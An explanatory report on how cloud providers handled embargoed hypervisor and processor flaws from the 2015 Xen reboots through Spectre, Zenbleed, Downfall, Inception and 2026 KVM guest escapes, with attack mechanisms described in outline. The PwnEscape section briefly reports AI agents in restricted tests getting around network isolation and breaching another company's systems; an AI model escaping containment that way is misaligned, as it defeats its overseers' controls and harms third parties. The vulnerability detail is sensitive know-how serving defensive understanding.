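On 2 March Amazon announced that it had extended live updates to most of its older hosts, so more than 99.9% of EC2 machines would avoid a reboot, according to The Register's *Xen bug latest* (2015). Customers with the remaining machines could restart them whenever they liked and be sure of landing on an updated host. Amazon had previously told them that restarting early would not help, so this gave them some control over the timing.

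Rackspace and Linode scheduled reboots from 2 to 9 March. Linode (2015) announced its plan on 27 February and told customers that they could not change their assigned times.

On publication day, AWS's *XSA Security Advisories* (2015) told customers that three of the flaws did not affect their data or machines. AWS had spent the previous week updating hosts, so customers could not tell from the notice whether their hosts had never been vulnerable or AWS had fixed them that week.

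### VENOM

In May 2015 Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), a flaw in the emulated floppy disk drive of QEMU, which many Xen and KVM systems use. QEMU stored a guest's commands to the drive in a 512-byte buffer and normally returned to the start of the buffer after each command, but for two commands it could fail to do so in time. A guest could then write past the end of the buffer and possibly run its own code on the host, according to CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* (2015).

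The early notice went through different channels from Xen's. According to *VENOM* (Geffner, 2015), CrowdStrike sent the details to a private list for operating-system makers on 30 April, 13 days before publication. CrowdStrike also worked with what it called major infrastructure providers.

AWS told customers on publication day that they were not at risk. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud built on KVM and QEMU, was still installing patches after the announcement and had not yet scheduled reboots for a few hosts. Its newest hosts already restricted what QEMU could do, so an attacker who took over QEMU should have been unable to reach the host or other customers. DigitalOcean did not say that its older hosts had this protection, and customers could not tell from its announcement which kind they were using.

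### October and December 2015

Linode rebooted its Xen hosts twice more before the end of the year. It announced the October reboots on the 16th and began them on the 19th, ten days before the flaw behind them became public. LizardNet's *Scheduled Reboots for critical Xen security fixes and KVM upgrades* (2015), a log kept by a Linode customer, later identified that flaw as XSA-148. AWS again told its customers that the published flaws did not affect them.

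On 10 December 2015, Linode announced reboots that would begin on the 13th and finish before the advisories were published on the 17th. This time customers could avoid the reboot by moving to KVM, which did not have these flaws. LizardNet's *Scheduled reboot for critical Xen security fixes* (2015) lists five advisories in this round. SoftLayer, which had started its 2014 reboots after publication, planned these for 15 December, two days before publication. Rackspace said it had no reboots planned, according to Darrow's *Yikes! Cloud Users Should Prep For a New Wave of Security Fixes* (2015).

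Providers changed how they handled Xen vulnerabilities more than how much notice they gave customers. Amazon went from rebooting almost a tenth of its fleet to updating nearly all of it live, and Linode began moving customers off Xen. But Amazon had given about two days' notice in 2014, and Linode still gave only about two days in March and October 2015 and three in December. Providers were fitting their testing and rollout into an embargo of roughly two weeks, which left little time to warn customers.

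Linode was still rebooting its remaining Xen hosts ahead of embargo dates in October 2017. Live updates spared Amazon's customers most of the disruption, but customers could no longer tell from scheduled reboots which hosts needed the fix, as they could in 2014.

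## Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 to 2018

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown lasted seven months, compared with the usual two weeks or so for the Xen flaws. It took longer because the flaws were in the processors and the fixes needed work from chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud providers. Treynor Sloss (2018) wrote in *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance* that most computers had contained the flaws for nearly 20 years.

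### How a discarded guess leaks data

A program often has to choose between two paths using a value that has not yet arrived from main memory. Waiting for the value can take more than 100 processor cycles, so the processor predicts the path and starts executing it, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

The discarded work still leaves a trace in the cache, and Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, showed how an attacker can read it:

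1. The attacker causes the processor to read a secret speculatively.
2. The next instructions load one of two memory locations, depending on whether one bit of the secret is 0 or 1.
3. The processor notices its mistake and discards the results, but the location it loaded stays in the cache.
4. The attacker times a read of each location. The faster one reveals the bit.

Horn described three variants, which differ in their first step. In Spectre variant 1, the processor reads past the end of a list, as it later did in L1TF Reloaded. In Spectre variant 2, the attacker trains the processor to guess wrongly where another program, such as the hypervisor, will jump next. That program then briefly runs the wrong code and leaks data.

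Variant 3, Meltdown, mainly affected Intel chips. These chips could pass a value from kernel memory to the next instructions before they finished checking whether the program was allowed to read it. According to *Meltdown* (2018), operating systems kept kernel memory mapped in every program's address space, and on Linux this gave an attacker access to all physical memory.

Variant 2 was the most direct threat to clouds. After 10 to 30 minutes of preparation, Horn's program could read the host kernel's memory from inside a KVM guest at about 1,500 bytes a second. That rate is fast enough to steal keys and passwords, though not model weights. Horn wrote the program for one version of the host's kernel, so an attacker would have had to adapt it for a real cloud.

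Meltdown was simpler to use, but it let a program attack only the kernel it ran directly on, which in a KVM guest is the guest's own kernel. DigitalOcean therefore believed that Meltdown did not expose its hosts. Variant 1 needed suitable code in the target. Horn had not found any already in the Linux kernel, so he supplied his own through a feature that lets users run small programs there.

### Host, guest and microcode fixes

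| Flaw | Provider's fix on the host | Customer's fix in the guest | New microcode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre variant 1 | Repair vulnerable code in the hypervisor | Repair vulnerable code in the kernel and programs | No |
| Spectre variant 2 | Retpoline or microcode | Retpoline, or a kernel that uses the microcode | Only without retpoline |
| Meltdown | Page-table isolation, where needed | Page-table isolation | No |

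Kernel page-table isolation (KPTI) removes nearly all of the kernel from each program's address space, so an attacker using Meltdown can read little of it. Retpoline is a compiler technique that Paul Turner invented at Google. It replaces the jumps that variant 2 exploits with instructions that trap any wrong guess by the processor in a harmless loop. Developers have to recompile their software to use retpoline, but not rewrite it.

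The provider's fix stopped one guest from reading another's memory, even if neither customer had patched anything, but it did not stop a hostile program inside a guest from reading that guest's kernel memory. AWS (2018) told customers that they had to patch their operating systems too. Microsoft's *Securing Azure customers from CPU vulnerability* said that the hypervisor fix did not require an update to customers' machines, and referred customers to their operating-system vendors for instructions. Both companies were right about attacks between guests, but a hurried Azure customer could have concluded that there was nothing left to do.

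Some customers could not finish patching their own systems until their provider acted. On 2 February, DigitalOcean told its customers that new Ubuntu and CentOS kernels included fixes for variant 2, but that these were not yet enabled on its platform. That May, AWS warned in *Additional Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosures* (2018) that some guest patches for a related flaw might not work until AWS had activated new Intel microcode.

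### The leak

Horn reported the two Spectre variants to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017, and Meltdown within the next two months. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, which would have been 30 August. It extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on fixes, as Intel (2018) told Congress.

Other people found the flaws in the meantime. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria finished a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel at once. Nine days later they learned that Intel already knew, according to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018). Horn lists ten outside researchers who reported the flaws before publication. A well-funded attacker could probably have found them too.

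The embargo's weakest point was Linux, whose developers make their changes in public. They had an explanation for the Meltdown fix, KPTI, that didn't reveal Meltdown. KPTI grew out of KAISER, a patch the Graz team had published by mid-2017 to stop attackers from working out where the kernel was in memory. But KPTI was a big change that slowed programs down, and the developers were clearly in a hurry. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who thought it looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

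On 26 December, an AMD engineer posted a patch to turn off KPTI on AMD processors. Lendacky (2017), in *[PATCH] x86/cpu, x86/pti* explained that AMD's design did not allow memory references, "including speculative references", to reach privileged data in this way. Readers could infer that speculation was the problem and that Intel's chips were affected, which was a much better clue than Amazon's mention of Xen in 2014.

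The news broke on 2 January. The companies brought publication forward to the next day, six days before the planned date.

### What the large clouds had fixed by 3 January

Google had known about the flaws longest because its own researchers had found them. It began installing fixes for variant 1 and Meltdown in September 2017. For several months, the only sure remedy for variant 2 seemed to be turning off some of the processor's features. Doing so slowed many applications considerably and could make an application's speed depend on what else was running on the same core. Retpoline avoided this slowdown, and by December Google had protected all its cloud services against the three variants. It used live migration to avoid reboots. Treynor Sloss reported that no customer had contacted support about the updates, so customers presumably had not noticed them.

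Amazon had to reboot some machines. On 14 December it emailed affected customers in one region, giving only "important security and operational updates" as the reason. The notice, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Reboot Maintenance* (2017), scheduled the reboots for 3 January but let customers restart their machines earlier. Customers had nearly three weeks to prepare, up from about two days in the 2014 Xen reboots. On the afternoon of 3 January, AWS said it had protected all but a "small single-digit percentage" of its machines and would finish within hours.

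Microsoft was further behind. It had already updated most of Azure, but some customers' machines still needed a reboot. Finn, in *Azure Schedules Maintenance & Downtime For January 9th*, reproduced Microsoft's earlier notice, which did not mention a flaw. Customers could start the maintenance themselves from 2 January, and Microsoft would begin rebooting the remaining machines on 9 January, the day the companies planned to disclose the flaws. Some Azure hosts would probably still have been vulnerable at disclosure even if the flaws had stayed secret until then.

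After the leak, Microsoft ended the self-service period and began rebooting machines at 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on 3 January. Customers who had expected a week to choose a convenient time got about two days at most. Those who ran copies of a service in Azure's redundancy groups could keep it running, because Microsoft rebooted only some of a group's machines at a time.

### DigitalOcean and other providers outside the embargo

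DigitalOcean learned of a possible Intel flaw only in the week it became public, and complained that Intel's "strict embargo" had limited its ability to work out the effects. DigitalOcean's blog describes what followed in unusual detail.

| Date in 2018 | DigitalOcean's progress |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Tells customers it may have to reboot their machines |
| 5 January | Is waiting for patches, which it expects on the 9th |
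| 19 January | Has begun formal testing of a kernel with fixes for all three variants |
| 26 January | Has finished testing |
| 5 February | Begins rebooting its hosts |
| 17 April | Finishes the last of its 12 data centres |

DigitalOcean's last hosts were unpatched for 104 days after publication. It spent the first 33 days obtaining and testing fixes, which it could have done earlier if Intel had told it about the flaws sooner, and the other 71 days rebooting hosts. Xen's early-notice list usually gives two weeks' notice. With that much notice and the same pace, DigitalOcean would still have been rebooting hosts in early April. To finish by publication, it would have needed several months' notice or a faster way to update its hosts.

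Smaller companies had to improvise. RamNode (2018), a hosting firm, posted on 3 January that it knew of the flaws and was preparing a response. In an update, it told customers with KVM machines that it would begin rebooting hosts at 4 p.m. the same day. DigitalOcean gave at least 24 hours' notice of each reboot, but didn't carry out some of them for months. It also joined Linux kernel working groups, as it said many other cloud providers were doing, so the excluded companies could share some of the work.

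### The patches that went wrong

Intel released microcode for variant 2 in the second week of January but soon withdrew it after some computers became unstable. AWS had already installed new Intel microcode, and a small number of its customers' machines crashed or behaved unpredictably. By 12 January, AWS had turned off the parts of the microcode responsible, according to its *Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosure* (2018). DigitalOcean avoided the problem because it was still waiting to test the update.

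Microsoft's first Meltdown updates for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 created a worse flaw than the one they fixed. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the Senate that they let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Another Windows update stopped some AMD computers from starting. Manion, who worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US group that helps companies handle newly found flaws, blamed the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, the lack of time to prepare.

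Even patches that worked could slow machines down. The Register's *Amazon* (2018) put the loss at up to 30% for work that relied heavily on disks, networks or the operating system, and at little or nothing for ordinary desktop use. One AWS customer saw processor use jump immediately after a reboot, checked the server's configuration and found no explanation. The flaws were still under embargo, so customers could not learn what the patch was for. AWS later confirmed that its security update had caused the changes customers described.

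These reports came from individual customers, who had not run controlled tests. AWS said it had seen no meaningful slowdown for the overwhelming majority of workloads, and Google said none of its customers had reported one. The companies had an interest in playing down any slowdown, but they could see far more machines than any of these customers could. A customer whose workload did slow down would still have had to pay for more computing time.

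### Were customers safer with a provider that knew early?

Two days after publication, Google argued in *Answering your questions about “Meltdown” and “Spectre”* that public cloud users were in many respects better protected than companies running their own data centres. It said large providers can employ hundreds of security researchers and update millions of servers in days.

The comparison with DigitalOcean supports a narrower version of this claim. From 3 January until DigitalOcean rebooted a customer's host, a hostile tenant on the same host could have used the published description of variant 2 to try to attack the unpatched hypervisor. Early notice helped Google remove that risk for its customers by that date, and AWS within hours.

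But early notice only partly explains how customers fared. Microsoft also knew early and still had hosts to reboot on publication day. Google's customers avoided reboots because Google had built live migration years before, and its fix for variant 2 depended on an invention by one of its engineers. Customers could not have predicted either advantage just from knowing that their provider had been told of the flaws under embargo.

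Early notice also did little to protect customers during the embargo. Google took until December to deal with variant 2 everywhere, about six months after it learned of the flaw. In that time, anyone who had found the flaw independently could have attacked Google's customers. Intel said there was no indication of such attacks, but this is weak reassurance because Google's and AWS's monitoring later missed months of L1TF Reloaded tests.

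After 3 January, an AI lab renting from DigitalOcean knew that its hosts were vulnerable and could have moved its credentials elsewhere while it waited for the reboot. Customers of every provider lacked the information to do this during the embargo.

### Congress asks who was told

On 24 January 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They asked why the companies had left out other affected industries, including health care and energy, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

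Intel replied that a core group had developed the fixes first. Intel said it had then told certain customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, only what they needed to install the fixes, and required them to keep the information confidential until 9 January. None of the seven companies had told US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, or CERT/CC before publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the leak came first.

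Intel mainly defended the embargo by arguing that telling more technology companies would have increased the risk of a leak and was unlikely to have sped up the development or installation of fixes. The concern about leaks is plausible, but DigitalOcean's experience casts doubt on the claim about fixes, because a provider cannot test or install a fix for a flaw it does not know about. When the committee asked whether Intel had analysed the embargo's effects on other technology companies, Intel cited the general principles of limited disclosure and described no such analysis.

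The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) complained in letters dated 15 February that a handful of Chinese customers had received early notice of the flaws while the US government had not, and asked whether a foreign government could have exploited them. The letters cited press reports and offered no evidence that one had.

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 11 July 2018. Its chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the flaws became public, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. The witness list in the committee's *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018) included ARM but nobody from Intel, any other chip maker, or the three largest cloud providers.

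Manion thought the companies had handled the disclosure reasonably well, since rivals had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. But he also thought they had worried too much about leaks. CERT/CC usually tells a wider group, and in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had notified. He would have told more vendors and the US government, and he doubted that a secret this big could have been kept through a long embargo.

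Manion's suggestion would probably have helped DigitalOcean more than its customers. He wanted early notice to go to those who could fix a flaw or install the fix across many systems, and to those protecting critical infrastructure. A company that only rented machines would still have had to wait for publication.

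## Zenbleed, Downfall, Inception and the processor flaws that followed

Three more serious processor flaws became public in 2023: Zenbleed on 24 July, then Downfall and Inception on 8 August. Each let one program read data belonging to another program or to the operating system, and chip makers again prepared the fixes in secret. In 2026 the software defence against Inception turned out to have a gap, and customers had to finish fixing a separate set of AMD flaws themselves.

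### Zenbleed

A processor core keeps the data it is working on in registers. Programs use the widest ones for ordinary jobs such as copying and comparing text, so passwords and keys pass through them constantly. The registers take their space from a shared pool. When a program clears the upper half of a wide register, an AMD Zen 2 processor marks that half as zero and returns its space to the pool.

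Tavis Ormandy of Google found that the processor could do this speculatively and, when the speculation proved wrong, remove the mark after another program had already taken the space. The register then held the other program's data. In *Zenbleed*, Ormandy compared this to a common software bug in which a program keeps using memory it has released.

Cloudflare pointed out that the attacker reads the data directly from a register and so does not have to time a cache. Ormandy's program collected about 30 kb per second from each core, enough to catch passwords as people logged in. It worked across virtual machines because everything running on a core shares the same pool of registers.

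Ormandy reported the flaw to AMD on 15 May 2023, so the embargo lasted 70 days. AMD had microcode ready for its Zen 2 server chips, code-named Rome, but not for the desktop, laptop and embedded versions. AMD's *Cross-Process Information Leak* gives dates for those fixes between November 2023 and 15 April 2024, almost nine months after disclosure. The large clouds mainly use server chips, so the delay mattered more to small hosting firms that rent out cheaper desktop processors. These firms could use a software workaround from the day of disclosure. Ormandy (2023) warned in *CVE-2023-20593* that it might slow the processor but gave no measurements.

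### Downfall

Intel processors have an instruction called gather, which speeds up collecting data scattered around memory. Moghimi (2023) found that during speculative execution, gather could pass on data that another program had left in the core's internal registers. The flaw affected Intel's designs from Skylake, which he dated to 2014, to Tiger Lake.

Moghimi took two weeks to build an attack that stole encryption keys. He wrote that a malicious cloud customer could use the same method on another customer sharing the same physical core. He also thought the attack would be hard to detect because it looks much like an ordinary program.

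Moghimi reported the flaw on 24 August 2022. Intel confirmed it quickly and asked for a year-long embargo, according to CyberScoop. The flaw became public 349 days after the report, compared with seven months for Spectre and Meltdown. The affected chips were in most of the world's servers during that time.

Intel's fix was microcode that blocks the speculative results of gather. Intel warned that some workloads might see up to 50% overhead, and Moghimi links to a Tom's Hardware report of tests in which performance fell by up to 39%. Programs that rarely use gather should slow down much less. Moghimi advised against turning the fix off even on machines that run only such programs, because ordinary memory copying uses the same registers and attackers can supply their own gather instructions.

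### Inception

When a program calls a function, the processor stores the address to return to on a short internal list. Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi (2023), in *INCEPTION*, showed how to corrupt that list on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. The attacker trains the processor to predict a function call at a point in the kernel where there is none. Before the processor detects the error, it adds an address of the attacker's choice to the list. The next time the kernel returns from a function, the processor briefly jumps to that address and leaks data through the cache.

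The Inception attack read kernel memory at 39 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors. It found the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, in six of ten attempts, typically in 40 minutes. The researchers ran it from an ordinary program against the kernel of the same computer and did not demonstrate a leak between virtual machines. But a KVM host's kernel contains the hypervisor, so a provider could not safely rule out the same attack from a guest.

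The embargo ran from February to 8 August 2023. One possible defence was to clear the processor's predictions every time a program entered the kernel. On Zen 1 and Zen 2, the researchers measured an overhead of 93% to 239%, so their test programs ran at roughly half to less than a third of their normal speed. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, clearing the predictions had a lower overhead but did not remove all the dangerous ones.

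Linux instead adopted Safe RET, which guards each return individually. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Speculative Return Stack Overflow (SRSO)*, Safe RET's effect on performance depends on the workload, and the defences need up-to-date microcode to work.

### What AWS told customers

In 2023, AWS published short notices on Zenbleed (*CVE-2023-20593*), Downfall (*CVE-2022-40982*), Inception (*CVE-2023-20569*) and, in November, another Intel flaw (*CVE-2023-23583*).

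| Flaw | Date of AWS's notice | Affected? | Already fixed? | Completion date | Action for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenbleed | 28 July, four days after disclosure | Four machine types, with no risk between customers | Yes | Not given | None |
| Downfall | 8 August, disclosure day | Customers "not affected" | Protections in place | Not given | None |
| Inception | 8 August, disclosure day | Customers "not affected" | Protections in place | Not given | None |
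| CVE-2023-23583 | 14 November | 17 machine types | Yes | Not given | Bare metal only: reboot or load the microcode |

AWS gave no completion date in any of these notices. It said that microcode and software protected customers against Downfall and Inception. If that meant new microcode, some hosts were presumably vulnerable until AWS installed it. As with the Xen flaws of March 2015, customers could not tell when AWS had done so.

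AWS was probably right that the risk between customers was low, because Zenbleed and Downfall both require the attacker and victim to share a core, and AWS never runs two customers on one core at the same time. SecurityWeek reported an estimate by the security firm Wiz that 62% of AWS environments used Zen 2 machines and might be exposed to Zenbleed. That figure only measures how many environments had the chips, and Wiz's *Zenbleed* judged the flaw unlikely to have much effect in clouds. A lab could get much of the protection of unshared cores from any provider by renting machines with cores reserved for it, without knowing about a flaw in advance.

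The November flaw affected AWS's Trn1 machines, which contain AWS's own chips for training AI models. AWS updated the microcode on the hosts that run its virtual machines, but left bare-metal customers to install the update themselves.

Google Cloud also published a bulletin on Downfall, GCP-2023-024. Moghimi's list of companies' advisories links to it and to AWS's but has no entry for Microsoft. The list may be incomplete. Google's notices can be as vague about timing as AWS's. On 11 August 2026, for example, it announced in Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* (2026) that it had installed fixes for nine flaws in the Intel firmware that protects some confidential VMs, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it, but it gave no completion date. Google does sometimes give one, as it did that September in a bulletin on a flaw in its data-connection service.

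### A gap in Safe RET

Daniël Trujillo, one of Inception's discoverers, studied the subject further at MIT with Mengjia Yan. Safe RET works by putting a harmless address at the top of the processor's return list just before the kernel returns from a function. On Zen 2, the gap between cleaning the list and using it is only two instructions long.

Trujillo and Yan found in *TONTOU* that an attacker could get into that gap with an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop and run a different part of the kernel. Linux lets any program schedule a timer interrupt very precisely. While the processor handles the interrupt, the attacker uses Inception to corrupt the list again. When the kernel resumes, Safe RET has already done its cleaning, so the processor follows the attacker's address.

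Between 5% and 12% of the interrupts landed in the gap, according to The Hacker News (2026), and about 2% did so under the conditions the full attack needed. The attack still read a Zen 2 machine's kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. The program found the password file in five of ten attempts, in 18 minutes.

Trujillo and Yan reported the flaw to AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026. AMD asked them for consent to inform its customers, including cloud providers, under a confidentiality agreement. The Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 7.1.7* (2026) lists a fix by two AMD engineers dated 2 June. The flaw became public on 6 August, six months after the report.

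AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026, AMD-SB-7061) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to Linux's version of the defence, but does not identify the patch, a fixed kernel version or a CVE number. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-68480* (2026) recorded the Linux fix under that CVE number the same day, with a severity of 4.7 out of 10, but an administrator reading only AMD's bulletin would not have known what to install. Any provider that AMD had not told in advance had to start from that bulletin when the attack was already public.

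Intel decided that its processors needed no new fix, so a lab on Intel hosts had no patch to request from its provider. The researchers had caused wrong predictions on two Intel chips. They believed a complete attack was possible but had not built one on either chip.

### DigitalOcean reboots 1,600 hosts

DigitalOcean learned of Spectre and Meltdown only in the week they became public. AMD later gave it a few weeks' private warning of CVE-2021-26339, a flaw that let a guest freeze a processor core. In 2026 DigitalOcean was on AMD's notification list for Safe RET and heard about it in late July, roughly eight weeks after the date on AMD's fix.

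DigitalOcean said in a post of 24 August that it could not use a live patch because the compiler had copied the Safe RET code into other functions, which left no separate function to replace. All of its roughly 1,600 AMD hosts, in 12 regions, needed a new kernel and a reboot.

DigitalOcean built and tested the kernels on 29 and 30 July. Starting on 31 July, it copied the new kernel to every host in advance, moved customers' machines off each host by live migration, rebooted the empty host and put it back into service. This required spare hosts, and some migrations failed, so staff moved servers between fleets to make room. The company finished two-thirds of the hosts in three days and the last on 5 August, the day before disclosure. It reported "zero confirmed customer-facing impact".

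DigitalOcean could have done little with so short a warning if it had worked at the pace of its 2018 reboots, but this time it could move customers' machines to other hosts first. It also helped that the company had emptied and rebuilt hosts three weeks earlier because of a KVM flaw. Its post does not mention GPU machines, which providers often cannot migrate live, so the same approach may not work for the servers AI labs use for training.

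DigitalOcean (2026) told customers in a release note on 6 August that it had patched its AMD fleet and that they did not need to do anything. The note omitted the completion date, which customers learned from the blog post 18 days later. Google Cloud published 12 general security bulletins between 22 July and 4 September, none about Safe RET. Google, which also uses KVM, rents out machines with affected AMD generations, but its customers could not tell whether it had fixed the flaw or had never been exposed.

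As with Spectre, DigitalOcean's fix on the host did not protect a guest's kernel from programs inside that guest. A lab that let several people run programs in one Linux guest, or ran code written by its models there, would have been wise to update that guest as well.

### AMD Turin: patch, then stop and start

Google spelled out the customer's part in November 2026, when it told customers about three flaws in AMD's Turin server processors. All three are transient-execution flaws that AMD calls Transient Scheduler Attacks. AMD disclosed two of them in older chips in July 2025 and said then that the generation including Turin was not vulnerable, but it has now reversed that statement. A lab that moved its work to Turin machines because of the statement would have wrongly believed for 16 months that they were not vulnerable, as would its provider. The third flaw, CVE-2026-0004, is new and may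 let an attacker infer data in a core's L1 cache.

The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes how the repair is divided:

1. Google fixes its hosts, which stops attacks between virtual machines and from a virtual machine to the host. It had done this before the announcement.
2. The maker of the guest's operating system releases a patch, and the customer installs it.
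3. Google changes the description of the processor that each virtual machine receives, so that the patched guest can turn on its defences.
4. The customer stops the virtual machine and starts it again.

Until the last step, a program in the guest may still be able to read data from another program or the guest's kernel. Google warned that "Rebooting the guest OS isn't enough." A reboot restarts the operating system inside the same virtual machine, which generally keeps the processor description it started with. Stopping the virtual machine shuts it down completely, and Google sets it up again at the next start.

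Customers could not finish straight away. By 12 November Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had released the fix for the new flaw only in its unstable branch. Google offered no temporary protection while customers waited and did not explain how to tell when step 3 had reached a particular machine. A customer who stopped too early would have to do it again. Linux status files show whether many such defences are active, so a lab should at least be able to check after restarting whether its guest has turned them on.

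Google rated the problem medium severity, and neither company reported any attacks. The flaws matter most where a guest runs code that its owner does not trust. A lab that tests model-written programs alongside stored credentials has more reason to patch quickly than one whose guest runs a single trusted job.

### What a stop does to a long job

The affected machines include several general-purpose types, which a lab might use for preparing data, and the G4 type, which has GPUs and suits small inference jobs. Stopping a machine erases its memory, so a job that saves its progress once a day could lose almost a day's work unless the lab saves a checkpoint just before the stop. The checkpoint also has to be on storage that survives the stop, because clouds commonly erase the disks inside the host when a customer stops a machine.

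An ordinary reboot would also end the job, but the virtual machine would keep its place on the host. After a stop, the provider can give that place to another customer. If GPUs are scarce, the lab may have to wait to restart, so reserving capacity first would be safer.

The timing of restarts matters more when many machines work on one job. Suppose a job runs on 64 machines that must stay synchronized, and each interruption stops the job for 20 minutes. The lab loses more than 21 hours if it restarts the machines one at a time, but only about 20 minutes if it saves one checkpoint and restarts them all together. For an inference service, restarting one machine at a time works better because the others can keep answering requests.

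## The KVM escapes of 2026

DigitalOcean emptied and rebuilt some of its hosts because of Januscape, a flaw in KVM, three weeks before its Safe RET reboots. It was one of six Linux flaws published between June and November 2026 that could let a guest reach its host's memory. Five were in KVM and one in Linux's networking code. Researchers used two of them to read host memory on live clouds, at Vercel and DigitalOcean, but showed guests taking control of a host only on test machines.

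### Virtual machines inside virtual machines

Four of the six flaws depend on nested virtualization, a setting that lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Developers use it to test operating systems or run untrusted programs in small, disposable machines. An AI lab could use it to run code written by its models.

The setting makes it harder for the host to keep track of memory. A guest uses its own memory addresses, which the processor converts to real ones using a table that KVM maintains. An inner machine adds a second table, maintained by the guest. Suppose the inner machine uses address 100. The guest's table converts this to 500, and KVM's table converts 500 to 9,000, the real location. The processor cannot use the extra table directly, so KVM combines the two into a "shadow" table that converts 100 straight to 9,000. Whenever the guest changes its table, KVM must update the shadow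 table to match.

KVM also records what each page of the shadow table is for and where it is used. If those records are wrong, KVM may free a page that something still points to. The host then reuses the page for other data, which the guest may be able to read or change. Programmers call this a use-after-free.

Ordinary guests on modern processors do not need the shadow code, but nested virtualization still uses it, according to The Hacker News (2026). VirtFusion, which makes hosting software, warns in *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* that current Linux kernels turn on nested virtualization by default for Intel and AMD processors. A customer who never uses it is still at risk from another customer on the same host who does. Google Cloud told customers in July that Januscape could expose any virtual machine on an affected host, "whether nested or non-nested".

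### Four flaws from one researcher

The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported the first four flaws. All six require full control of the guest's operating system, which cloud customers normally have.

| Flaw | Affected hosts | Needs nested virtualization? | Shown on a live cloud | Shown on test machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape (June) | Arm | Not a stated condition | Nothing | Running code on the host |
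| Januscape (July) | Intel and AMD | Yes | Nothing | Crashing the host; Kim withheld the full escape |
| Zapscape (August) | AMD and some Intel | Yes | Nothing | Running code on the host |
| CVE-2026-89775 (September) | Arm | Yes | Nothing | No public demonstration |
| PwnEscape (October) | Linux hosts that process guests' packets | Not a stated condition | Reading about 32 bytes per packet | Crashing the host and running code on it |
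| CVE-2026-99312 (November) | AMD | Yes | Reading about 127 GB | Writing 32 bytes to the host kernel's memory |

ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) was a flaw in KVM's emulation of the Arm component that forwards interrupts from devices. A race between two operations could make KVM free the same memory twice. In *ITScape*, Kim published a demonstration that ran on an emulated Arm processor. Kim also has a version that works on real systems but has not released it.

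Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) was about 16 years old. When KVM needed a shadow page, it looked for an existing one with the right address but did not check that it was the right type. Usually the kernel detected the resulting inconsistency and shut down, along with every guest on the host. Less often, KVM wrote to memory it had already freed, which an attacker could use to run code. Kim released only the code for the crash, but *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) reports successful use of the flaw in kvmCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers to attack KVM in a controlled setting. The one-line fix checks the type as well as the address.

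Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) was a different mistake in the same shadow-paging code. KVM limits how many shadow pages it keeps and reclaims some when it reaches that limit. It checked that a table's top page was still valid before reclaiming pages instead of afterwards, so it could keep using a page it had just freed. On Intel, the attack also requires the host to offer guests two table formats at once.

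Kim published a working escape from an emulated AMD host running Linux 7.1.3 in *Zapscape*. That version had fixed Januscape only a month earlier, so a provider that had installed it promptly was still vulnerable to Zapscape. Kim wrote that adapting the program to a real cloud would not be difficult.

The September flaw probably affected the fewest hosts, because nested virtualization on Arm is experimental and off by default. KVM could skip clearing an old address from the processor's cache, which let a guest read and write a page that the host had freed. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reported that Kim said the flaw allowed an escape, but nobody had published a program that demonstrated one.

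### Reading host memory at Vercel and DigitalOcean

In August 2026, Vercel offered a prize to anyone who could break out of one of its sandboxes, the small virtual machines it rents out for running untrusted code. According to Yibelo's *PwnEscape*, OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier that AI agents in restricted tests had got around their network isolation and eventually breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hostile program inside an AI lab's virtual machine could therefore be the lab's own model.

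Paulos Yibelo and colleagues at the security firm pwn.ai looked for a way to escape a virtual machine without going through the hypervisor. Linux can postpone calculating a packet's checksum, a number used to detect errors, and record where to write it later. A guest could set that location inside the packet's address header. The host checked the header, found it valid, and then overwrote part of it with the checksum. As a result, each packet the guest sent could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory to the guest.

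Vercel confirmed the leak on its live sandboxes, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Yibelo also crashed a host with two packets and took full control of a host, but only on pwn.ai's own machines, which copied Vercel's set-up. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets.

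At an assumed 10,000 packets a second, the leak would yield 320 kilobytes a second, compared with about one byte a second for L1TF Reloaded. An attacker would still have to search the leaked data for anything useful.

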